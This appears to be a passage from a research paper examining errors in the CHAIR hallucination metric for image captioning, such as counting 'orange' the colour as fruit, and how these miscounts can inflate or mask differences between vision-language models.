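CHAIR also makes errors of its own, because its script cannot always tell what a word means. Wang and Lai examined the 440 hallucinated objects that it counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO images, and found that 127 were miscounts:

- In 80 cases, the script took the color orange for the fruit.
- In 44 cases, it misread a verb form. "Seated", for example, became "seat" and then counted as a chair, while "tied" counted as a necktie.
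- Two cases were negations, such as "no dog", and one fitted none of these patterns.

Without the miscounts, the model's CHAIRi falls from 9.5 to 7.2 and its CHAIRs from 57.8 to 46.0.

Many of the other 313 objects were doubtful too. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 check them against the images twice, without telling it which system had written each caption. It judged only 58 of them absent both times, and 99 absent at least once. In 114 cases, the word did not refer to the object that CHAIR had counted, as when CHAIR counted a "vessel sink" as a boat. Another 33 objects were in the image but missing from the annotations, and 41 were borderline cases. Wang and Lai also mixed in 35 real objects as a control, and Claude judged none of them absent both times.

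For LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 9 of 431 counted hallucinations were miscounts of the first kind, so they probably had little effect on Lee's results. They could, however, explain small differences between newer models. VISE lowered the CHAIRi of Qwen3-VL-8B by about 0.4 points, while the miscounts alone account for 2.3 points on Wang and Lai's images. If training makes a model write "orange" or "seated" slightly less often, its CHAIR score can improve by 0.4 points even if it still invents the same objects.
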